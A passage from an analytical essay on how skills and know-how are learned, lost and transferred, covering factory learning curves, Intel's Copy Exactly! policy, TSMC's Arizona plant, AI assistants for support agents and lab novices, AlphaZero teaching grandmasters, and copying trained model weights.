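The highest rates are hard to believe, since they imply that a shipyard that closed for a year could need up to three times as much labour for its next ship. Thompson's work suggests that such figures can arise when a yard switches to a type of ship that takes more work, because an economist who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours per ship for forgetting. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, a study based on records from inside a firm, likewise concludes that missing data can produce large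 but false rates of forgetting.

The shipbuilders may have learned less than it seemed. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose along with the amount of equipment, and that quality fell, with more ships developing serious cracks that endangered their crews. Workers who build faster because they have more cranes or weld less carefully have not necessarily gained skill, so an economist who counts all of the improvement as learning will also misjudge how much skill can be lost.

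Benkard's estimate is therefore more convincing for a factory with sharp swings in output, but it may not apply to factories in general, because aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely and Lockheed's staff turnover was high. Benkard suggests that firms might slow the loss by avoiding layoffs, even if some workers then have too little to do.

These figures cannot safely be extrapolated to a halt as long as the one MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. At 4 per cent a month, twenty idle years would raise labour per unit 23-fold in the example above, but Lockheed's first TriStar took only about six times as much labour as its best. People who restart an old process ought to do no worse than the original beginners, because they have some records and know that it can be done. However, the Soviet and British bomb builders had both advantages and still took longer than the Americans.

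## Moving a factory's know-how to a new crew or country

The Soviet and British bomb builders had to manage without the Americans' help. A company that opens a second factory wants the new crew to succeed, and it can hand over the drawings, buy the same machines and send some of the old crew to teach. This is about as close as a human organisation can come to copying itself, so any difficulty that remains is hard to blame on secrecy, rivalry or lost records.

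### What a company pays to teach a new factory

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what it costs a company to get a manufacturing technology working in a plant abroad. Economists had tended to assume that a firm could use its knowledge in a second country for almost nothing. The costs Teece counted included the engineers' time before and during the design work, the research staff who solved unexpected problems, the training of the new workforce, and the losses while the plant was starting up and running badly.

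He left out the cost of knowledge that arrives inside the machines or in blueprints and technical specifications, so his figures mostly cover the cost of teaching people things such as how to organise the work, run the process and control its quality. Von Hippel reports that these costs averaged 19 per cent of the total across 26 international projects, and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. For a plant costing $50 million, the average would be $9.5 million and the range $1 million to $29.5 million.

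These percentages are shares of a project's whole budget, so they depend on the price of the buildings and machines as well as on how hard the skill is to teach. A low percentage therefore does not prove that the knowledge was easy to pass on. Teaching that costs $10 million is 20 per cent of a $50 million project but only 2 per cent of a $500 million one.

The cost fell each time a company transferred the same technology again, and it was lower when the recipient already had experience. Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, add that technologies also cost less to move if they were older or if more firms were using them. They suggest that all these results occur because people gradually write down a technology as they use it. That could explain why repeat transfers cost less, since they can use documents paid for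 during the first. But the engineers who carry out the transfers also get better at teaching, a skill that may be as unwritten as the one they teach, and this would lower costs too.

Kogut and Zander sent questionnaires about 35 major Swedish innovations and learned of 82 cases in which a company had passed the ability to manufacture one of them to a plant abroad. They scored each technology on how easy it was to write down, how easy it was to teach and how complex it was. The harder a technology was to write down or teach, the more likely the company was to transfer it to a subsidiary it fully owned rather than license it to another firm.

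Many economists would explain this by mistrust. A licensee might leak the technology or refuse to pay what it is worth, so a company keeps its most valuable knowledge inside. Kogut and Zander think mistrust is not needed to explain it. People who have worked in the same firm share habits and a vocabulary, so they can teach one another more easily than they can teach strangers, even if everyone is honest. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data, because knowledge that is hard to teach is also hard to describe in a contract.

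Teece's average also needs to be treated with care because he could study only the transfers that companies had decided to attempt. Kogut and Zander note that Italy invested strikingly little abroad for such a rich country, and guess that Italian firms could not easily move knowledge that depended on close ties with their neighbours. If companies don't try to transfer the knowledge that is hardest to move, Teece's 19 per cent is too low for manufacturing know-how in general.

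### Whether haste costs more

If a company is in a hurry, it can send more engineers and train people before the building is ready. One would expect to pay for this. In a separate study of 20 projects, Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated how much. The usual measure is an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in cost when a project takes 1 per cent less time. For a project with cost C and duration t,

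ε = −(ΔC / C) / (Δt / t)

With an elasticity of 2, shortening a 40-month project by one month, or 2.5 per cent, would add about 5 per cent to its cost. Teece found that speeding up a project did raise its cost, and raised it more when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. That makes sense, because people who rush an unfamiliar process will repeat more of one another's mistakes before anyone understands them.

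A much larger study found the opposite for most projects. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated the same kind of elasticity for 459 oil and gas investments worldwide between 1997 and 2010. It was negative for about 88 per cent of them, so the company could have finished sooner and spent less. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million per project. Only 12 per cent of the projects would have cost more if finished sooner.

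The two results may be compatible. Teece assumed that a firm has to trade time against money, which is true of a project with no slack. Most real projects seem to have plenty of slack, since equipment stands idle while people wait for a decision, and everyone on the site still has to be paid. So the time a transfer takes in practice is a poor measure of the time it needs. However, an oil or gas project is mostly construction, and the $6.3 million saving includes that construction, so it doesn't show that the staff could have learned their jobs a month sooner.

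Practice may be harder to speed up than construction. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that UK fertility clinics that built up experience faster gained less from the same amount of practice and had lower success rates. The effect was stronger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Perhaps staff had too little time between patients to work out what had gone wrong. If factory crews are similar, a company can save time by ordering machines earlier, but it cannot save as much by fitting two years of practice into one.

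### Copy Exactly!

Learning by practice is particularly hard in chip factories because the results take so long to appear. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months before anyone can test the finished chips. Engineers measure success by yield, the share of chips that work. When yield falls, any of those steps might be responsible.

Intel develops a new manufacturing process in one factory and then moves it to others. In the 1980s, the receiving factories could buy newer machines than the development team had used, or change steps they thought they could improve. Each change seemed sensible, but yields tended to fall after the move, and the factories took a long time to recover.

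Intel's answer was a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which it had adopted by the 1990s. The receiving factory copies everything that might affect the process, unless this is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. That includes the make and settings of each machine, and even the lengths and diameters of pipes. An engineer who wants to do something differently has to justify the change.

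The engineers then check the copy in stages. They compare what goes into each machine, such as the pressure and purity of a gas, then how the machine behaves, then the wafers after individual steps, and finally the finished chips. A match at the end is not enough, because two factories could get the same measurement at one step for different reasons and then diverge later. To keep the factories matched afterward, engineers from all of them review any improvement that one finds, and either every factory adopts it or none does.

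It may seem wasteful to copy a pipe that probably doesn't matter. A simple model shows why it can still be sensible. Suppose a new factory differs from the old one in N details, and each difference has a small chance p of spoiling the chips. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 500 differences and a chance of only 0.5 per cent for each, this is about 92 per cent. The factory would almost certainly have a problem, and its engineers would have 500 suspects. Let L be what it costs to find and correct a harmful difference, including the chips lost in the meantime, and k what it costs to copy the detail in the first place. Copying pays when

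k < p × L

If L is $20 million, the firm should be willing to spend up to $100,000 on copying a detail that has a 99.5 per cent chance of being irrelevant. (The numbers are invented, but L is certainly large for a factory that costs billions and takes months to test a change.)

Copying a whole process can pass on what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Visitors who copied a whole TEA laser got the wire length right this way, and a similar rule for ingredients might have preserved the impurity that Fogbank needed.

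The method has obvious drawbacks. A factory has to give up local improvements or wait until all the others agree to them, and it copies the original's bad practices along with the good ones. The method also needs an original that works. Copying could not have fixed Intel's 10-nanometre process, which arrived years late in the 2010s because the company could not get good yields from it anywhere.

No controlled comparison shows how much Copy Exactly! achieved. Intel described faster starts and better-matched yields, but its machines and its understanding of the process were improving over the same years. The reasoning behind the policy is still persuasive, at least for processes that nobody fully understands. When engineers know which details matter, they can save money by copying only those.

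Intel could copy everything in a factory except the staff, whereas some writers expect firms of AI workers to copy their staff too. Intel's new technicians had to learn to run the process, usually by working beside people who already ran it. Kogut and Zander mention the same practice in the transfer of aircraft technology to Japan, where manuals set out the procedures but engineers and workers also moved between the sites.

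### TSMC goes to Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is making the best-known recent attempt to move a factory's skill to a new country. In May 2020 it announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona, with production due to begin in 2024. Construction started in 2021.

In 2021, before the building was ready, TSMC began sending hundreds of newly hired American engineers to its factories in Taiwan. Most stayed between 12 and 18 months, working beside people who were running the same kind of process. Some struggled because much of the conversation and many of the documents were in Mandarin, so they relied on translation software and on colleagues who were willing to explain. Trainees who cannot follow a conversation about a broken machine miss the kind of knowledge that people pick up in person.

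TSMC also sent experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. By the spring of 2024 it had about 2,200 employees there, and press reports said around half of them had come from Taiwan.

In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, announced that production would slip from 2024 to 2025. The delay turned out to be shorter. The factory made its first trial wafers in 2024 and began volume production in the last quarter, still within the original target year.

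In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said in a webinar that the yield, or share of usable chips, from early production in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said only that the yield was comparable to Taiwan's.

Either result is remarkable for a new factory with a partly new crew, but it is hard to say how remarkable, because TSMC did not publish the yields themselves. If the Taiwanese plants were at 90 per cent, a yield four points higher would mean that Phoenix was wasting 40 per cent fewer chips than they were, but if they were at 60 per cent, it would mean only 10 per cent fewer. Cassidy was also speaking for a company that wanted to reassure its customers and the American government, which was about to give it $6.6 billion in grants.

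TSMC had also chosen a fairly easy transfer. The process belonged to a family it had used in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers had already had four years to find the faults. Teece found that older technologies are cheaper to move, so we would expect a smooth start. Since so many of the staff were Taiwanese, we cannot tell from the yields how well the Americans would have done without them. TSMC had shown that it could reproduce its results in another country by moving machines, procedures and a large number of people together.

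By 2026 the factory was in its second year of volume production, and its output included Nvidia's AI processors. TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. In January 2026 it said that the building for a second factory was complete, that it would install the equipment during the year, and that it expected to start volume production with a more advanced process in the second half of 2027. TSMC had been using that process in Taiwan since the end of 2022. The company also chose its dates to suit demand, subsidies and the progress of the building, so the gap of almost five years doesn't show how long the skill takes to learn.

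### What held the factory up

Liu said TSMC's factory was delayed because there were not enough workers with the specialised skills to install equipment in a chip factory. News coverage often treated the delay as proof that Americans lacked the skill to make chips, but the know-how Liu described was for building a chip factory, not running one. Taiwanese contractors had built one after another for decades, while few American electricians and pipefitters had ever worked on anything similar.

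| Difficulty | What happened | Kind of skill involved |
|---|---|---|
| Installing equipment | TSMC blamed a shortage of specialised workers for the delay it announced in 2023 | Building a chip factory |
| Labour relations | Unions opposed visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers; the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023 | Little, though they disputed whether local workers had the skills |
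| Permits and regulations | Wei said that the project took at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan, and that TSMC had spent $35 million on drawing up some 18,000 rules | Knowing what local officials require |
| Running the process | American engineers trained in Taiwan for up to 18 months | Making chips |

The unions rejected TSMC's explanation. They said American workers were capable of the job, accused the company of using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour, and complained about site safety and management. We cannot tell how many of the lost months each cause accounts for, because a short-staffed installation crew will also work more slowly if it is in a dispute with its employer or waiting for a permit.

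The causes of the delay are hard to identify, but training probably added little to the length of the project. Construction began in 2021 and volume production started more than three years later, so even an engineer who spent 18 months in Taiwan could be back long before the factory needed them. If construction had taken half as long, training might have become the bottleneck.

The cost looks similar. Suppose that TSMC trained 600 engineers for 18 months each, and that salary, travel and housing came to $150,000 a year per person, a figure chosen only for illustration. The total is

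600 × 1.5 × $150,000 = $135 million

or about 1 per cent of the original $12 billion budget. This would put the project below the bottom of Teece's range, but it leaves out the Taiwanese teachers, the staff who moved to Arizona and the losses during the start-up, all of which Teece would have counted. TSMC has warned investors that its overseas factories will reduce its profit margin by two to three percentage points at first. That estimate also covers higher wages, dearer materials and the smaller scale of the sites, so most of it has nothing to do with teaching.

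### The second shift

TSMC moved people, machines and procedures together, so it is hard to tell where the skill had been. A car factory offers a cleaner test, because a new crew took over the same machines in the same building. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a production year of detailed records from one assembly plant of a large car maker. The plant had just introduced a new model and reorganised how workers built it.

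At first the cars averaged about 75 defects each, most of them minor faults that workers could correct before the car left the plant. After eight weeks the average was about 25, and it kept falling more slowly for the rest of the year.

For the first weeks the plant ran only one shift. When it added a second shift with different workers, their defect rate began close to the level the first shift had reached by then, and the two shifts improved together afterwards. If the newcomers had followed an ordinary learning curve for individuals, they would have started near 75 defects and worked their way down.

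Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important to the plant's learning but did not retain most of what it learned. A worker might notice that a part did not fit properly and report it. An engineer would then adjust a tool, change the order of the steps or ask the supplier for a better part. After that, anyone who did the job would benefit, including people who had never heard of the problem.

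Two other results support this. The operations that gave the first shift the most trouble generally also troubled the second, as we would expect if the difficulty lay in the equipment or the design rather than the people. And when more workers were absent and others had to fill in, defects rose only a little.

Lockheed, by contrast, seems to have lost a large part of its factory's experience when it laid off workers and moved them between jobs. The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference. A car worker repeats a task of about a minute hundreds of times a day, so a newcomer can learn it quickly, and the plant has good reason to measure and improve it. Lockheed's workers did long, varied tasks on a few dozen planes a year. Skill is easier to build into tools and procedures when the work is already divided into small, identical pieces.

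The second shift also had help that a factory in another country would lack. The first shift still worked in the same building, the managers and engineers already knew the line, and the newcomers may have learned from the people they took over from. The study measured defects in a product that others had designed, so it does not show whether the new workers could have set up the line themselves.

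The plant still needed people who could learn. When it started building more versions of the car later in the year, defects rose again. The improved tools and procedures dealt with faults that someone had already found, and both shifts now had to find the new ones.

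## Machines that learn from experts and teach novices

The second shift at the car plant started well because the first shift had put much of what it learned into tools and procedures. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to do the same with experts' judgement by building it into software that any beginner can use. If this works, a skill could spread much faster than experts can teach it, because one program can serve thousands of people at once.

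### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The first such programs, called expert systems, followed rules that their builders wrote after interviewing specialists. A system might have hundreds or thousands of these rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, then suspect this infection". MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind test, specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts, but doctors never used it routinely. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, note that the expert systems of the 1980s helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success.

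Finished expert systems were easy to copy, but their rules were hard to produce. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An interviewer could spend months with a specialist and still miss a lot, because experts leave out many of their decisions, as the surgeons did when they described a colonoscopy. The rules also went out of date. Digital Equipment Corporation had a successful system for configuring computer orders, but its engineers had to keep revising thousands of rules as the company's products changed.

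Machine learning makes the interview unnecessary. Programmers give a model many examples of work done well and badly, and it picks up the patterns that distinguish them, even if nobody knows what those patterns are. It could therefore capture skills that experts cannot put into words, as long as the skill leaves traces in the record. (A transcript of Checkhov's measurements would probably not have mentioned that he greased the silk on his nose.)

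### An assistant for customer support

Customer support by text chat leaves an unusually complete record, since everything the agent tells the customer is in the chat. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents who worked for a large American software company, some through subcontractors. Most were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from owners of small American businesses. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The best agents often asked more questions before diagnosing the problem.

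Training people for this job is expensive. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* cites industry estimates that about 60 per cent of agents leave each year, that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000, and that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker agents. Even so, a supervisor can discuss only a small fraction of an agent's conversations.

The developers of the assistant started with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past chats. Each chat had labels showing whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. These labels let the developers find the patterns that best predicted a quick solution. They also trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

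During a chat, the assistant suggests replies and links to the company's documentation. The suggestions are visible only to the agent, who can edit or ignore them. The assistant suggests nothing if its training data has too few examples of a problem.

After a small randomised pilot, the company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. Because some agents received it before others, the researchers could make the same kind of before-and-after comparison that economists used for the colleagues of scientists who had died. Simply comparing agents with and without the assistant would have been misleading, because those who received it were already solving more problems per hour beforehand.

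With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 per cent. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the paper, agents in their first month improved by 46 per cent, and those with more than a year's experience did not improve.

New agents solved about two problems an hour at first. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the assistant but only two months with it, and agents with the assistant were solving more than three after five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise this more cautiously, saying that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. On that comparison, the assistant replaced at least four months of experience. Agents who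 received it in their fifth month soon began to improve as quickly as those who had used it from the start.

The best agents gained so little because the suggestions came partly from their own past work. The suggestions may also have distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they would have written a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

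### When the assistant stopped working

A beginner who sends a good reply written by software has not necessarily learned to write one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason, since output per hour can rise whether agents are learning or just following suggestions. They got a better test from occasional technical failures, when the assistant stopped making suggestions to many of the agents for a few minutes or hours. One failure happened because an engineer crashed the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle.

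When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15 per cent shorter as soon as an agent had access to it. If it failed a month later, the agent was hardly any faster than before getting it, but after three months the agent was faster even without its help. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start became much faster during failures, while those who had tended to ignore them showed no such improvement, even after many months.

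The agents do seem to have learned something, and it took them about three months, but I would not rely on the size of the effect. The assistant rarely failed, and its failures may have come at unusual times. The estimated gain during failures was sometimes larger than the gain when the assistant was working, which skill alone can hardly explain. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn. The test measured only how quickly agents finished, not whether they had become better at diagnosing problems.

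The researchers also scored how similar the agents' chats were, with 1 indicating the same meaning. The average similarity between chats by the most and least skilled agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. Different chats by the same highly skilled agent scored about 0.67, so the assistant closed roughly half of the gap. The weaker agents' writing changed more, which suggests that they were coming to write like the stronger ones, though two agents can write alike without being equally good at working out what is wrong.

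The top agents could not sell their knowledge slowly, as a master could in Garicano and Rayo's model, because the company already had their chats. It generally paid them nothing extra for supplying the examples. This removes one cause of delay. But over time the best agents also followed more of the assistant's suggestions, which slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when customers bring new problems.

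### People from the wrong occupation

Every agent in that study already had the job. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Harvard Business School and Stanford, tested whether AI could also help people do the work of a different occupation. The experiment took place at a large British firm, which Fortune (2026) identifies as the financial technology company IG. The task was writing articles for the company's website, and there were three groups: web analysts, who write them regularly; marketing specialists, who do related work but seldom write them; and data scientists and software developers, whose work is unrelated.

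Vendraminelli and colleagues asked participants to come up with an idea for an article and then write it, and randomly chose who could use an AI tool built for the purpose. The tool narrowed the gap with the analysts more for marketing specialists than for technology specialists. It also helped more with ideas than with writing. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point where the tool can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap.

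Interviews afterwards suggested why. According to Fortune, the marketing specialists treated the AI's text as a draft they could judge and improve, because they knew what makes such an article work. The technology specialists treated it like technical documentation and aimed mainly for brevity and directness. This fits Polanyi's view that a document helps only people who already have much of the skill.

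The least skilled workers gained most in the customer support study, while at IG the people who knew least about the work gained least. This may be because even new support agents were already training for the job and knew something about the product. They could also tell quickly from the customer's next message whether a suggestion had worked, and someone editing an article gets no such feedback.

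Vendraminelli told the American Association for Physician Leadership, "Expertise is irreplicable. No technology can substitute for it." That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which covered one kind of task at one company with one tool. If a model can write an article as well as an analyst, a software developer can get past the wall by leaving the model's text unedited. The company would then have a good article even though the developer had learned little about writing one.

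### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work is harder for software to help with, because a model cannot do the physical work. AI companies and governments want to know whether models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills, so researchers have started to test this in randomised trials. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

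They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks. The participants worked alone and received no technical instruction. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the internet without AI, and the rest the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main question was how many would complete a core sequence of three tasks. Hardly anyone did, and AI made no detectable difference:

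| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages represent five people and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

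AI seems to have helped more with growing cells. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner on average, which was significant. Even when they did not finish, people with AI generally got further through the intermediate steps.

The 55 per cent may be the more surprising figure. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor who shows them how to avoid contamination and recognise healthy cells. More than half of the novices managed it in eight weeks with only the internet. They may have learned some of it from videos, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Collins found that demonstration can teach skills that words fail to convey,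 and for this task the demonstration evidently did not always have to be in person.

Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, much like the technology specialists at IG, may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They also acknowledge that four hours of training may not have taught people how to use the models well. The models are now more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI could help a novice today.

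AI made a much larger difference when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Unlike the laboratory participants, who had to do the work with their own hands, these novices could get the whole answer from the model, so their higher scores do not show that they learned anything.

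### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In these studies, the machines' knowledge came mostly from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any human. It may therefore use ideas that no coach could teach, but it cannot explain them in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

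AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea, or concept, corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. From a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best and compared it with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for the simplest vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the better line at least as high a score at every step:

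v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are AlphaZero's internal numbers after t moves of the better and worse lines, respectively. For concepts about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Once the researchers had a vector for a concept, they could search for other positions where the same inequality held and use them as puzzles to illustrate it.

Many of the vectors were useless because they described ideas that players already knew or that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in the puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that they could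 reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 1.7 per cent of the original concepts passed both stages.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be lost. Even a very good practitioner could overlook such a detail, like the two millimetres of wire in the sapphire experiments.

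The test had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without any name or description of the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
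|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because it divides by 16 both times.) The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Ryle's weak chess player had every maxim and still played badly, while these four had only examples and no maxims, but already knew an enormous amount about chess.

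The study had no control group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who saw its lines for unrelated positions. We therefore cannot tell whether the four players learned the particular concepts or just to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, and argue that such strong players already look for non-obvious moves. This is plausible, but they thought the comparison with random positions was necessary when the student was a machine.

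With so few puzzles, chance could also have affected the results. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

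### The source or the learner

With expert systems, most of the delay came from collecting a specialist's rules, which might take years, whereas copying them might take minutes. For work that leaves a good record, machine learning has removed much of that delay. The support agents had suggestions from their first day with the assistant, and grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's moves whenever they liked. Most of the remaining delay is the time people need to learn.

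This limits how much even a perfect teacher could help. Suppose that waiting for instruction, or searching for it, takes up a share f of the time a person needs to learn a skill, and that practice takes up the rest. A machine that removes all of the waiting and leaves the practice unchanged can speed up learning by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f)

Instant answers could let people learn twice as fast if half of their learning time is spent waiting, but only 11 per cent faster if a tenth is. A qualified surgeon's first 250 prostate operations are nearly all practice, so instant answers would save little of that time. To speed up the surgeon's learning much, the machine would also have to make the practice more effective, for example by pointing out mistakes the surgeon would otherwise miss.

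The support agents seem to have sped up much more than this, reaching in two months the level that others reached in six. But the software was still doing part of the work, and when it failed after one month, the agents were hardly better than before. The chess study gives a more direct comparison between learners. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, the weaker version of AlphaZero had improved as much as it would have in tens of thousands of steps of self-play. The grandmasters, who are among the best human learners for this task, still missed more than half of the new puzzles. However, they had limited time to study, and no one has tested what they would have achieved with a year.

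For much skilled manual work, getting the skill into a machine is also still slow. Nobody has thousands of recordings of people clamping a sapphire crystal, labelled with how well each attempt went, and a camera might not show how hard the experimenter was pressing. Before a machine could teach that skill, people would have to do the work many times while instruments recorded it, or the machine would have to learn by doing the work itself.

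## Copying a trained AI model

Once one machine has learned a skill, others may not have to learn it, because they can run a copy of the trained model. A company could then copy its AI workers as exactly as Intel copied its factories.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in many lectures that copies of a digital model can share knowledge far more efficiently than people can. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he compares two kinds of computer. One would work like a brain and rely on the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed unless a younger machine had learned to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". The other is an ordinary digital computer, which can run exactly the same model as many other machines. Thousands of copies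 can learn from different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton calls such copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do practically anything a person can. Google could run a million copies of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy whole teams that work well together, and a central model would absorb what all the copies learned. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calls the essay informal speculation and says he is 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

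Engineers can transfer a model's skill to another machine by copying the weights exactly, averaging them with the weights of other copies, training a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, or giving the second model written instructions. Exact copying is about as fast as Hinton and Patel suggest. The other three methods matter when the receiving model already has knowledge worth keeping.

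### Eighty seconds

Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, sending the file takes

(10¹² × 8 bits) / (10¹¹ bits per second) = 80 seconds

In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they pool what they have learned. He has put the content of a sentence at about 100 bits. A teacher speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleep, would need about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits.

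An exact copy of a trained model includes even the abilities that nobody could put into words, and no transfer of human expertise comes close in speed or fidelity. But running a trillion-byte model takes most of the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, so Patel's remark that another copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies" may be right about the file but leaves out the cost of the hardware.

The number of bits is a poor measure of how much skill is transferred. A file of random numbers of the same size would also take 80 seconds to copy. If engineers stored each weight in two bytes instead of one, the transfer would take 160 seconds, but the model would be hardly any better.

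They can also pass on a new skill with a much smaller file. Engineers often teach a model something by training a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, while leaving the original weights alone. In the notation of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the adapter changes a table of weights W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 8, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers and W₀ almost 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many. If the same saving applied to the whole model, a machine that already had the original weights could receive the new skill in about a third of a second.

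People save effort in the same way, since a speaker needs to supply only what the listener lacks. One sentence about shortening a wire could have made a faulty laser work, because the listener already knew how to build the rest. Comparing a sentence with a full set of weights therefore exaggerates the gap between human teaching and copying a model. But much of what a new surgeon lacks can't be put into words, and an exact copy of an experienced surgeon's knowledge would include it.

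An exact copy also overwrites whatever the receiving model had learned. If two copies of a model have been trained for different jobs, copying one onto the other erases the second one's training for its job.

### Averaging what the copies have learned

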